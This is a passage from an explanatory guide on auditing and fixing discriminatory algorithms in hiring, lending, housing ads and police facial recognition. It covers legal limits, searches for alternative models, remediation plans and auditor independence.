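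Banding is an easier variant that treats scores as equal when the difference between them is too small to mean anything. If a score can vary by five points, the employer has little reason to prefer 77 to 74. Relman Colfax notes that US courts have accepted banding in employment tests. The employer still has to choose among tied applicants, and a tie-breaker such as a referral from current staff could bring the gap back.

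If people cause the gap, the fix has to change what they do. Recruiters could record their own view before they see the score, or give a written reason for overruling it. Virginia ODGA suggests sending uncertain cases to a person, such as those with predictions between 45% and 55%. Reviewing these cases takes staff time, and reviewers have biases too, so the employer should compare their decisions by group before and after the change.

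Withdrawing the system makes sense if no usable target exists, if a fix fails in live use, or if the gap is serious and the tool has little business value. The organisation should compare the tool with whatever will replace it. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, so ending the pilot didn't end the bias. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that organisations should address the deeper causes of discrimination and not just optimise a system afterwards. She finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud, but suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of effort.

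### Legal limits on using group membership

In the United States, the employer could not legally close its gap by letting women through with 70 points while requiring 75 from men. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies whichever group would benefit. Congress wanted to end "race-norming", in which agencies ranked applicants only against others of their own race.

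An employer should assume that a CV score counts as a test. Several fixes that Virginia ODGA lists are then unlawful or risky in hiring, including different thresholds for each group, separate models for each group, and extra review only for rejected members of protected groups. The guidebook does say that separate thresholds and models need a legal justification. Reviewing everyone just below the cut-off is much safer than reviewing only the women. The 1991 ban doesn't cover age or disability, but separate laws do, and disability law can require an employer to adjust a test for an individual applicant.

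Credit law similarly bars lenders, with narrow exceptions, from using a protected characteristic or a close proxy for one as a variable in their models. One exception lets lenders set up "special purpose credit programs" for disadvantaged groups. In 2024, the rules allowed these programs to require that participants share a characteristic such as race or sex, but a lender should check whether that is still allowed.

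Measuring results by group and then applying one model and one cut-off to everybody is legally safer, but the risk depends on when the employer makes changes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. The city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used them. Employers have more freedom to design a fair test before anyone takes it, so comparing models on past data is safer than discarding scores applicants have already received. The law is less settled on training methods that use group membership when the finished model doesn't, and an employer should get legal advice before using them.

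### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Changing the features, the settings or the random starting point of training may be enough to change the gap. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that developers who have this choice may have to justify the model they pick.

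Suppose the vendor offers three versions of the CV scorer. Accuracy is the share of past cases in which the model's recommendation matched a later assessment of the applicant.

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 81.0% | 190 | 0.72 |
| B | 80.7% | 193 | 0.86 |
| C | 78.5% | 215 | 0.93 |

Before seeing these results, the employer and the vendor agreed to accept a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy and to choose the model with the highest impact ratio within that limit. The minimum accuracy is therefore 80.0%. Models A and B qualify, and B has the higher impact ratio, so the employer chooses B.

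The employer would have kept A with a tolerance of 0.2 points and chosen C with a tolerance of three points, so the tolerance belongs in the written plan with the other thresholds. Organisations differ widely on what tolerance is reasonable. In an example from Virginia ODGA, the agency gives up five points of overall accuracy, from 90% to 85%, to raise accuracy for the worse-served group from 80% to 84%.

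The chosen model must also pass other checks. Relman Colfax would reject an alternative that created a significant new gap for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or made predictions meaningfully less accurate for another group. The employer should also test the chosen model on cases left out of the search, because the smallest gap out of 60 models is probably due partly to luck.

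In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas use an extreme example to show why fresh data matters. A rule could memorise the right answer for every past applicant and accept every new one. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a fixed formula can't define an acceptable alternative, and that courts have to judge whether a proposed model would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of performance can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches. In some of their tests on real data, randomly generated alternatives reduced the gap without reducing performance.

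Critics of such searches object that they could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule for developers who keep retraining with the same procedure. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most:

p = 1 − [(t − 1)/0.05 + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

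A gap can't shrink below zero, so the expected gain from training one more model is at most p times the best gap found so far. If that gap is 10 percentage points, the limit is 4.4 points after 10 models, 1.1 after 60 and 0.2 after about 450. The developer stops when a gain of that size would be worth less than the cost of training another model. If a model costs $200 and a one-point reduction is worth $1,000, the developer stops once the limit falls below 0.2 points, which could take about 450 models and cost about $90,000.

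The rule is cautious because it assumes almost nothing about the models. If better models are rarer than worse ones, which is plausible, the limit halves. In experiments on public data sets related to credit and housing, the actual gain per new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases became tiny after fewer than 10. So a developer can pay for at least a short search if training is cheap. But the rule covers only one training procedure, and better features or a better target might help far more than retraining another thousand models.

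A person who sues usually has to point to a better alternative but lacks the vendor's computing power, training data or model access. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether one exists without building it. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve showing the best performance possible at each size of gap, and extrapolates it to a model as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model performs worse than the curve predicts for its gap, a better alternative probably exists.

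The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data its developer trained it on. These are much less to ask for than a copy of the model, but a court may have to order the vendor to provide them. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with one measure of performance and one of fairness. Until someone tests it on real hiring or lending models, a vendor will have good grounds to challenge the extrapolation.

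### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

The hardest question in practice has been how much accuracy a company must give up. Upstart uses machine learning and data on borrowers' education to decide who gets a loan and at what price. In 2020, after two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination, Upstart agreed with them to let Relman Colfax monitor the model.

The monitor found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But the impact ratio for Black applicants' approvals was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for seeking alternative models. The monitor tried different combinations of variables and settings, and focused on two of the resulting models.

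| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller, with a ratio of at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Error is measured in points on a confidential scale. The monitor estimated that chance could easily move the current model's average error by 10 points, which is one standard error. It argued that Upstart had implicitly accepted errors in that range when it adopted the model, so an alternative within the range should count as good enough. Model 2 qualified and Model 4 didn't. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions instead of Model 2 itself.

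Two further tests supported the monitor. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the current model did. In a separate experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on data from the original period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans, although the search for that model had used some of the later data. The profit figures support Upstart, but they are calculated as if the current model's predictions were exactly right, which makes any other model look worse.

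Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but refused this one. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the investors who fund its loans are sensitive to small errors. It also wanted to compare the two models' errors directly and consider the uncertainty in the difference. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

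The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose models A and B from the hiring example each scored 5,000 cases. The standard error of A's accuracy is about 0.55 points, so B, which is 0.3 points behind, is well within the monitor's range. But if the models disagreed on only 49 cases, with A right on 32 and B on 17, McNemar's test gives a z of 2.14, which makes B significantly less accurate by Upstart's approach.

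Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether B is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether three more mistakes per 1,000 applicants matter. The monitor's range doesn't show that either, because the range depends on the amount of data. With 20,000 cases, the standard error would shrink to 0.28 points and the range would exclude B, even though B would be no worse than before. The monitor acknowledged that with more rounds of testing its range would have been closer to 5 points, and Model 2 would have been barely inside it.

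The monitor's practical argument is stronger than its statistical one. Developers tune the current model to score well on one measure, so alternatives often score slightly worse on it. A company that accepts no drop in that score will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming what the monitor calls "window-dressing". The monitor accepted that a court might still side with Upstart. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on employment law gives some support to Upstart's position, since it would require an alternative to work equally well.

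A company can avoid much of this dispute by setting its tolerance in terms of outcomes it cares about, such as wrong decisions, defaults or lost profit. Its existing practice is a good starting point. Some lenders keep using a model until a common measure of its accuracy has fallen by more than 5% on newer data. Such a lender will struggle to justify rejecting a model with a smaller gap for a drop in accuracy that it already accepts in routine use.

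## Writing the remediation plan and checking that it worked

In the search for alternatives, the employer chose model B because its impact ratio on past applications was 0.86, against 0.72 for the model in use. No applicant benefits until somebody installs model B, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement will hold for new applicants. A remediation plan is a written commitment that covers both problems by setting out what the organisation will fix, who is responsible, the deadline, the target and how someone will check the result. New York City's audit law doesn't require a plan even after a poor result, but an employer that finds adverse impact and does nothing will have trouble explaining that in court.

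### Grading severity and deciding whether to stop

How fast the organisation should act depends on the size of the gap, what an affected person loses, whether that loss is reversible, how many people the system judges each week, and how strong the evidence is. A loss is reversible if, for example, an employer can invite a rejected applicant to a later interview, but not if someone has spent a night in a police cell. The scale below is one way to combine these factors, and each organisation will need its own deadlines.

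| Grade | Typical finding | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A clear gap in errors that can cost people their liberty, home, income or medical care | Stop using the output the same day, unless a tested safeguard already protects those people |
| High | Adverse impact in hiring, credit or housing | Interim protection within a week and a fix within three months |
| Moderate | A reliable but small gap, or a large one that could be chance | A fix at the next update, or more data by a set date |
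| Low | A small gap in a decision that matters little | A note in the file and another look at the yearly assessment |

The organisation should agree on the severity grades before it has a finding to grade, because a manager who depends on the tool will be tempted to call every gap moderate. It should also be willing to act on weaker evidence when the stakes are higher. If an agency suspects that its fraud tool wrongly accuses one group more often, honest claimants may be wrongly accused while the agency waits for a larger sample.

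Immediate suspension makes sense when further use could cause serious, irreversible harm that no lesser measure would prevent. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use, and to tell the vendor and the authorities, if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Some organisations suspend use without such a duty. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition (LFR), which scans the faces of passers-by, after identifying "potential accuracy and bias risks", according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The force also commissioned two independent studies of its algorithm, described in its *LFR understanding the results* (2026).

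Short of a pause, the organisation can limit the tool's use, for example by letting it recommend applicants but never reject them. It can also have people review the output, but that protects applicants only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the tool, so the organisation should test them by planting a few wrong scores among the real ones.

### A specimen plan

In this example, model A scored 1,000 men and 500 women over six months and selected 500 of the men and 180 of the women.

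| Part | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | CV scorer (model A), customer service jobs, 1 April to 30 September 2026. Selection rates of 50% for men and 36% for women; impact ratio 0.72 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.82) |
| Severity | High. Another 70 women would have passed at the men's rate |
| Interim protection | From 12 October, the tool rejects nobody. Recruiters read every application below the cut-off, about 32 a week, without seeing the name or score. This continues until the retest meets the target |
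| Cause | The model marks down career breaks, which don't predict performance among either men or women |
| Fix | Replace model A with model B, which ignores career breaks. One cut-off for everyone |
| Owner | Head of recruitment, by name, with authority to switch the tool off |
| Deadlines | Model B in use by 1 December 2026; retest result by 30 June 2027 |
| Target | An impact ratio for women of at least 0.80, with the whole 95% interval above 0.72, and no new adverse impact against any other group in the test plan |
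| Retest | Every new applicant from 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, and at least 1,000 men and 500 women |
| Stopping rule | Stop using the scores if the ratio is below 0.72 at a halfway check on 1 March, or if the retest misses the target |
| Redress | Rescore all 820 rejected applicants with model B and offer those who pass an interview for the next vacancy. Withdraw no existing offers |
| Disclosure | Tell the vendor now. Publish the finding and the target with the next audit summary, and the retest result whatever it is |

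The owner should be someone who can act on a bad result. A data scientist who can measure the gap but can't switch off the tool is a poor choice.

The retest counts the tool's own recommendations, before recruiters read the applications it rejected. Otherwise, careful recruiters could close the gap even if the model hadn't improved, and the gap would return when they stopped reading the rejected applications.

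The employer can't identify the 70 women who would have passed at the men's rate, because that figure comes from comparing two groups. Offering interviews only to women would also raise the legal problems described in the section on fixes. Rescoring all 820 rejected applicants avoids both problems, if the employer still has their applications. Some applicants will have found other jobs, and an interview months later is worth less than one at the time, so a plan for a more serious harm may need to include compensation.

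### How many applicants the retest needs

The retest has to distinguish the ratio the employer expects, 0.86, from the old ratio of 0.72. With 1,000 men and 500 women, the measured ratio has to reach roughly 0.81 to meet the target for women, because a lower result would leave 0.72 inside the confidence interval. A model with a true ratio of 0.86 would meet the target about 80% of the time, and a model no better than the old one would meet it about 3% of the time.

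A pass is strong evidence that the tool has improved, but it doesn't prove that the true ratio is above 0.80. If the true ratio were 0.86, proving that it was above 0.80 would take about 2,700 women and twice as many men, which is nearly three years of applications for this employer. The employer should therefore keep adding new applicants to the results after the retest.

A retest is much easier to pass if it requires only "no significant gap". With 100 men and 50 women, such a test would miss the original gap of 50% against 36% more than six times in ten, so an employer could close the finding without changing anything.

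The applicants also have to be new. Suppose the vendor tries 20 versions of the model on the same 1,500 applicants, and none is really better than model A. Chance will raise some of the measured ratios and lower others. If the ratios varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 0.82 by luck alone. Versions of one model usually agree about most applicants, so the actual boost from luck would be smaller. But testing the best-scoring version again on those 1,500 people would repeat the lucky result.

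The vendor should score the new applicants with model A as well, though nobody should act on those scores. If model A now also gives a ratio of 0.86, the improvement came from a change in who applied and could disappear with the next recruitment campaign.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A settlement between Meta and the US government contained many of these parts. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department sued in June 2022, alleging that Facebook's algorithms for choosing which users saw housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. A court approved the settlement six days later. Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum the law allowed, stop using a tool that aimed housing adverts at people who resembled other users, and build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

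An advertiser's choices, such as location, define an eligible audience, and Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience actually sees the advert. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 58% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 8%. For race, the variance is the share of the actual audience that would have to move to another category to match the eligible audience. This measure doesn't cover the advertiser's choices, so an advert aimed only at mostly White neighbourhoods could have almost no variance.

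The US Department of Justice and Meta agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, about six months after their settlement. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes phased targets, regular compliance reports and an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. The court would settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024, giving both as the share of adverts that stayed within each limit.

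| Limit on variance | Target, 300 or more views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target by between 3.4 and 8.0 percentage points, but the targets still allowed sizeable gaps. About one in six adverts with at least 300 views had a racial variance above 10%, and the targets didn't cover adverts with fewer views.

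Guidehouse recalculated the results and got exactly the same figures as Meta. That confirms the arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, because records of individual users weren't available. It tested the earlier steps on synthetic data and found that the results were sensitive to how Meta estimated race. Meta based its estimates on names and addresses, and used a 50% probability threshold to assign people to groups. Guidehouse accepted that threshold as common practice. A similar method mislabelled many Black voters in North Carolina, so the race figures are less certain than the sex figures.

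Guidehouse also found that some samples of the eligible audience were too small and that the calculation left out some views, for instance when Meta didn't know a user's area. It worked out the largest effect these two faults could have had, and Meta's margin was larger than that. A reviewer's report is more useful when it calculates how much the limitations could have changed the result than when it only lists them.

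The targets themselves face stronger objections. *External evaluation of discrimination mitigation efforts* points out that they count views rather than people, so showing one woman the same advert five times counts as much as showing it to five women once. They also permit levelling down. If 600 men and 400 women see an advert meant for equal numbers of each, the variance is 10%. Showing it to only 400 men brings the variance to zero, but no more women see it. The terms would also have let Meta apply the system only to small advertisers. In the researchers' tests with real adverts, the system did reduce variance, but it raised the cost of each person reached, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people.

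A better plan would have added a second target, such as a minimum number of different people reached in each group. The employer in the specimen could also level down, by selecting fewer men, so it should report both selection rates next to the ratio so that readers would notice if it did.

The agreement set court oversight and regular reviews to last until 27 June 2026, which has now passed. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. Those reports don't show how Meta performed in the last 22 months of the agreement. A plan with an end date should name who will keep measuring after it.

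### Other settlements that require testing

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI lending models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest agreed to test its models for fair-lending problems, adopt written policies governing them and report to her office. Unlike a promise to repair one model, a duty to keep testing also covers models the company builds later.

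In the 2024 settlement of *Louis v. SafeRent*, SafeRent agreed to stop providing its tenant-screening score for applicants with housing vouchers. An outside organisation that the plaintiffs accepted would have to validate a new score before it could be used for them. This gives the company a reason to finish the test quickly. In the specimen plan, by contrast, the tool stays in use during the retest, so the employer needs the stopping rule.

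### The British police reverse a fix

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face from CCTV or a phone. The software returns possible matches whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. A false match can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a government-commissioned test of the software. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 images. The table shows how often the software found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned someone else when the person wasn't there.

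| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for White women. The rate for White women is based on very few false matches, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the difference between Black women and Black men is also large. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would nearly remove the problem and lower the true match rate by only 1.6 percentage points.

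Police chiefs raised the match threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, according to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They reversed the decision a month later. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of fewer leads. According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

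The drop was far bigger than the laboratory's figures would suggest. Real police images are often blurred or badly lit, which probably lowers the scores of true matches, so the police may well have missed genuine suspects at the stricter setting. But some of the lost leads must have pointed to the wrong person, since the change was meant to remove those. The reported percentages cover all leads, whether or not they were correct. The police could have run a sample of old, solved cases at both thresholds and counted the correct identifications at each. Without that count, a month of complaints was weak evidence for returning to the earlier setting.

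They could also have compromised between the two settings by keeping the lower threshold for the most serious crimes, or by requiring a second, independent comparison for any match that the stricter threshold would have excluded.

With the threshold lowered again, protection depended on human review. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every possible match and seek other evidence before acting. The police reissued their training and guidance on these checks, but the checks were already in place before the test, and the laboratory had explicitly left human review out of its evaluation.

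In 2026, police inspectors found that safeguard unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises press coverage of their November report, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some didn't look for enough other evidence. In a few cases, heavy reliance on a match led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

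Disclosure was also slow. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, in *Police*), the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the public report came out in December 2025, 21 months after the first warning. The data protection regulator heard only about a week before publication, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

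Late disclosure and poor records make redress difficult. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's blog post about the inspection, reports that police don't always log their use of the technology. Someone who became a suspect because of an unlogged search may never find out, and the police can't easily trace them.

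The same post gives 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% recorded under the stricter threshold, which suggests that the police hadn't brought that threshold back, although the two figures may not cover the same systems. The Home Office and the police chiefs declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that the software finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, the software didn't reach that rate at thresholds of 0.85 and above.

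The government's longer-term fix is a new algorithm, part of a £26 million national system. In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that police would test it in operation "in the coming months", and that it could run at settings with no statistically significant bias. The old algorithm also had no statistically significant bias in false matches when it was set to 0.85. So the setting police choose for the new algorithm, and whether they keep it when the number of leads falls, matter at least as much as the change of supplier.

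A planned law could make another quiet reversal harder. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor how police use biometrics and enforce standards. How much this body helps prevent such reversals will depend partly on whether police have to tell it when they change a threshold.

### Keeping a finding open until the retest

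In the police case, responsibility was divided. The Home Office bought the algorithm, a chief constable set the threshold on behalf of all forces, and each force ran its own searches and felt the loss of leads. Nobody had to reduce false matches to a particular level by a particular date. Jones describes the threshold as a balance between fairness and the need to find true matches, but without numbers that balance can shift after any complaint. With a target such as "no group's false match rate above 1%", the police chiefs would have had to either keep the stricter setting or admit that they were abandoning the target.

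A target can also lose its meaning if the starting point changes. Suppose the employer's ratio is 0.72 when the plan begins, 0.66 the next quarter and 0.69 the quarter after. A report that compares each quarter with the last would show an improvement of 0.03, although women are worse off than at the start. Every progress report should therefore include the original ratio.

A fix can move the harm to other people, as it did when Amsterdam's corrected welfare model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The police threshold carries a similar risk. At 0.90, the software made no false matches in the laboratory's test, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database and only 87% of the Black ones. A missed match does no harm to an innocent person in the database, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and a miss could leave a Black family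 waiting longer for news. The retest should measure both kinds of error for every group in the original test plan.

The owner of a finding should keep it open until the retest meets the target, not close it when someone installs the fix or sends out new training. If too few people have applied by the deadline, the owner should extend the retest and leave the interim protection in place, even if recruiters are tired of reading 32 extra applications a week.

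## Technical team, internal unit or outside reviewer

In the specimen plan, the head of recruitment is responsible for replacing model A. If the same person also decides whether the retest met its target, they will be judging their own fix, and they may want it to pass because their staff are tired of reading rejected applications. The employer could leave that decision, and the rest of the assessment, to the technical team that builds or configures the system. It could also use an internal review unit, made up of its own staff who did not build the system and do not report to those who did, or hire an outside reviewer, a person or firm with no part in building, selling or using the system.

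### The technical team

The technical team knows things about the data that nobody has written down. Suppose that since an update in March, the recruitment software has recorded applicants who withdraw as rejections. An engineer who worked on the update will leave those applicants out of the count, while an outside reviewer may report a gap between groups that is largely due to people who took other jobs. The team also already has the records, so it can repeat the test whenever the model or the cut-off changes, which a reviewer who comes once a year can't do.

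The technical team has a stake in the result. Engineers who have spent six months on a model can make it pass without falsifying anything, by choosing a longer period, combining the data for two jobs or picking another measure. And if they misread a data field when they built the tool, they will probably misread it again when they test it.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who work on AI systems. They said they had to justify fairness work in organisations driven by deadlines and budgets, and that internal fairness programmes were fragmented and unevenly applied. Nine interviews make the worry about pressure plausible, but they can't show how much it changes test results. The study also didn't compare teams that test their own systems with teams whose systems someone else tests.

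### An internal review unit and the example of banks

An internal review unit keeps most of the technical team's access while working at some distance from that team. Many large companies create this separation through the three lines model. The staff who build and use a system are the first line and manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set the rules and challenge the builders' work. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

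At the employer with the CV tool, the technical team would calculate the ratios, compliance staff would approve the test plan and repeat the main calculations, and internal audit would check that the assessments took place and that nobody closed a finding early.

Banks have long practiced this separation. Before a bank relies on a model, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan, people who didn't build it examine its assumptions and data. Later they compare its predictions with what happened. Bankers call this independent model validation.

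The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced on 17 April that SR 26-2 had replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance that much advice on AI audits still cites. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, also issued the new text.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a handbook booklet on model risk. *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) had recommended the booklet's questionnaire as an unusually complete audit checklist. Its questions may still be useful, but a bank can't present them as current official guidance.

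The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Standing is the easiest of these to neglect. An employer can check for it by asking when its review unit last delayed a launch or had a model changed.

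The guidance is also less of a rulebook than its reputation suggests:

- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.
- It doesn't require a separate validation department. The regulators consider the rigour of a review more important than the organisation chart, although they do mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators.
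- It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a screening tool built on a language model. A bank has to decide for itself how to control one.

Organisations that copy the banks face a more basic problem, because the guidance defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, a validator could correctly approve a model that predicts defaults well but rejects far more Black applicants than White ones. An organisation that wants its validators to look for such gaps has to include this in their written instructions.

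The best-known argument for internal review of AI is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. It proposes that a company's own staff audit a system before launch, when it is still easy to change. The auditors define the scope, interview the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. Outsiders rarely see a system at that stage, or the early drafts and discarded options that explain why it was designed as it was.

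Even so, members of an internal unit work for the same employer as the people they review, and their careers may depend on the same executives. Outsiders also have no particular reason to believe them. For example, a claimant who suspects a benefits agency of bias is unlikely to be reassured if another department of the agency reports finding none.

### Paying the person who judges you

An outside reviewer is more believable to that claimant, has no product to defend and may have seen the same fault at other organisations. But the organisation under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The problem is worse where standards are vague. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, point out that auditors then use their own benchmarks, and that companies have an incentive to pick the auditor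 whose benchmarks suit them.

The best test of how much this matters comes from factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Plants had to hire a private firm each year to measure their pollution. The plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

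The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the ordinary system, and the others got audits with different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
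- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The table compares the share of pollution readings within the legal limit according to the auditors and according to these checks.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
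|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles from boilers, while the checks found that 59% did.

Some firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. The change therefore didn't come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

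Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

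The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show which of them worked. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution as soon as the bonus began. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if the fee had stayed too low to pay for the measurements.

### How far Gujarat applies to AI

Auditors of AI systems face the same temptation when the client hires and pays them. But Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings, and nobody has shown that AI auditors commonly invent results. The 80% figure is evidence that changing how auditors are paid and checked can greatly change their behaviour, but it doesn't predict how large the effect would be for bias audits.

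The penalties differ too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water at about one plant in ten, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a plant. New York City's audit law doesn't penalize employers for a poor impact ratio. Honest auditors might make the published ratios in New York more accurate without giving any employer a reason to narrow a gap.

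Measurements of an AI system are easier to repeat than measurements of smoke in one respect. Smoke disperses, but an employer can keep the records, so a second analyst should get exactly the same ratio. Checking an AI system is harder in another respect, because the checker has to question the test plan as well as the arithmetic. If an auditor pools 50 jobs and the pooling hides a gap in three of them, a checker who follows the same plan will get the same reassuring figure.

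An employer can borrow parts of the scheme without waiting for a regulator. People who aren't responsible for the tool, such as the board's audit committee, can choose the reviewer and agree a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings. A second analyst can then recalculate the results for some jobs from the original records. If each job has a 20% chance of a recheck and the reviewer has misreported five, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The jobs should be selected after the reviewer has delivered the results, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be rechecked.

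If a reviewer's quote wouldn't cover the hours needed to obtain the records, examine each job and interview recruiters, the reviewer probably doesn't plan to do all of that.

### Two studies of the same vendor

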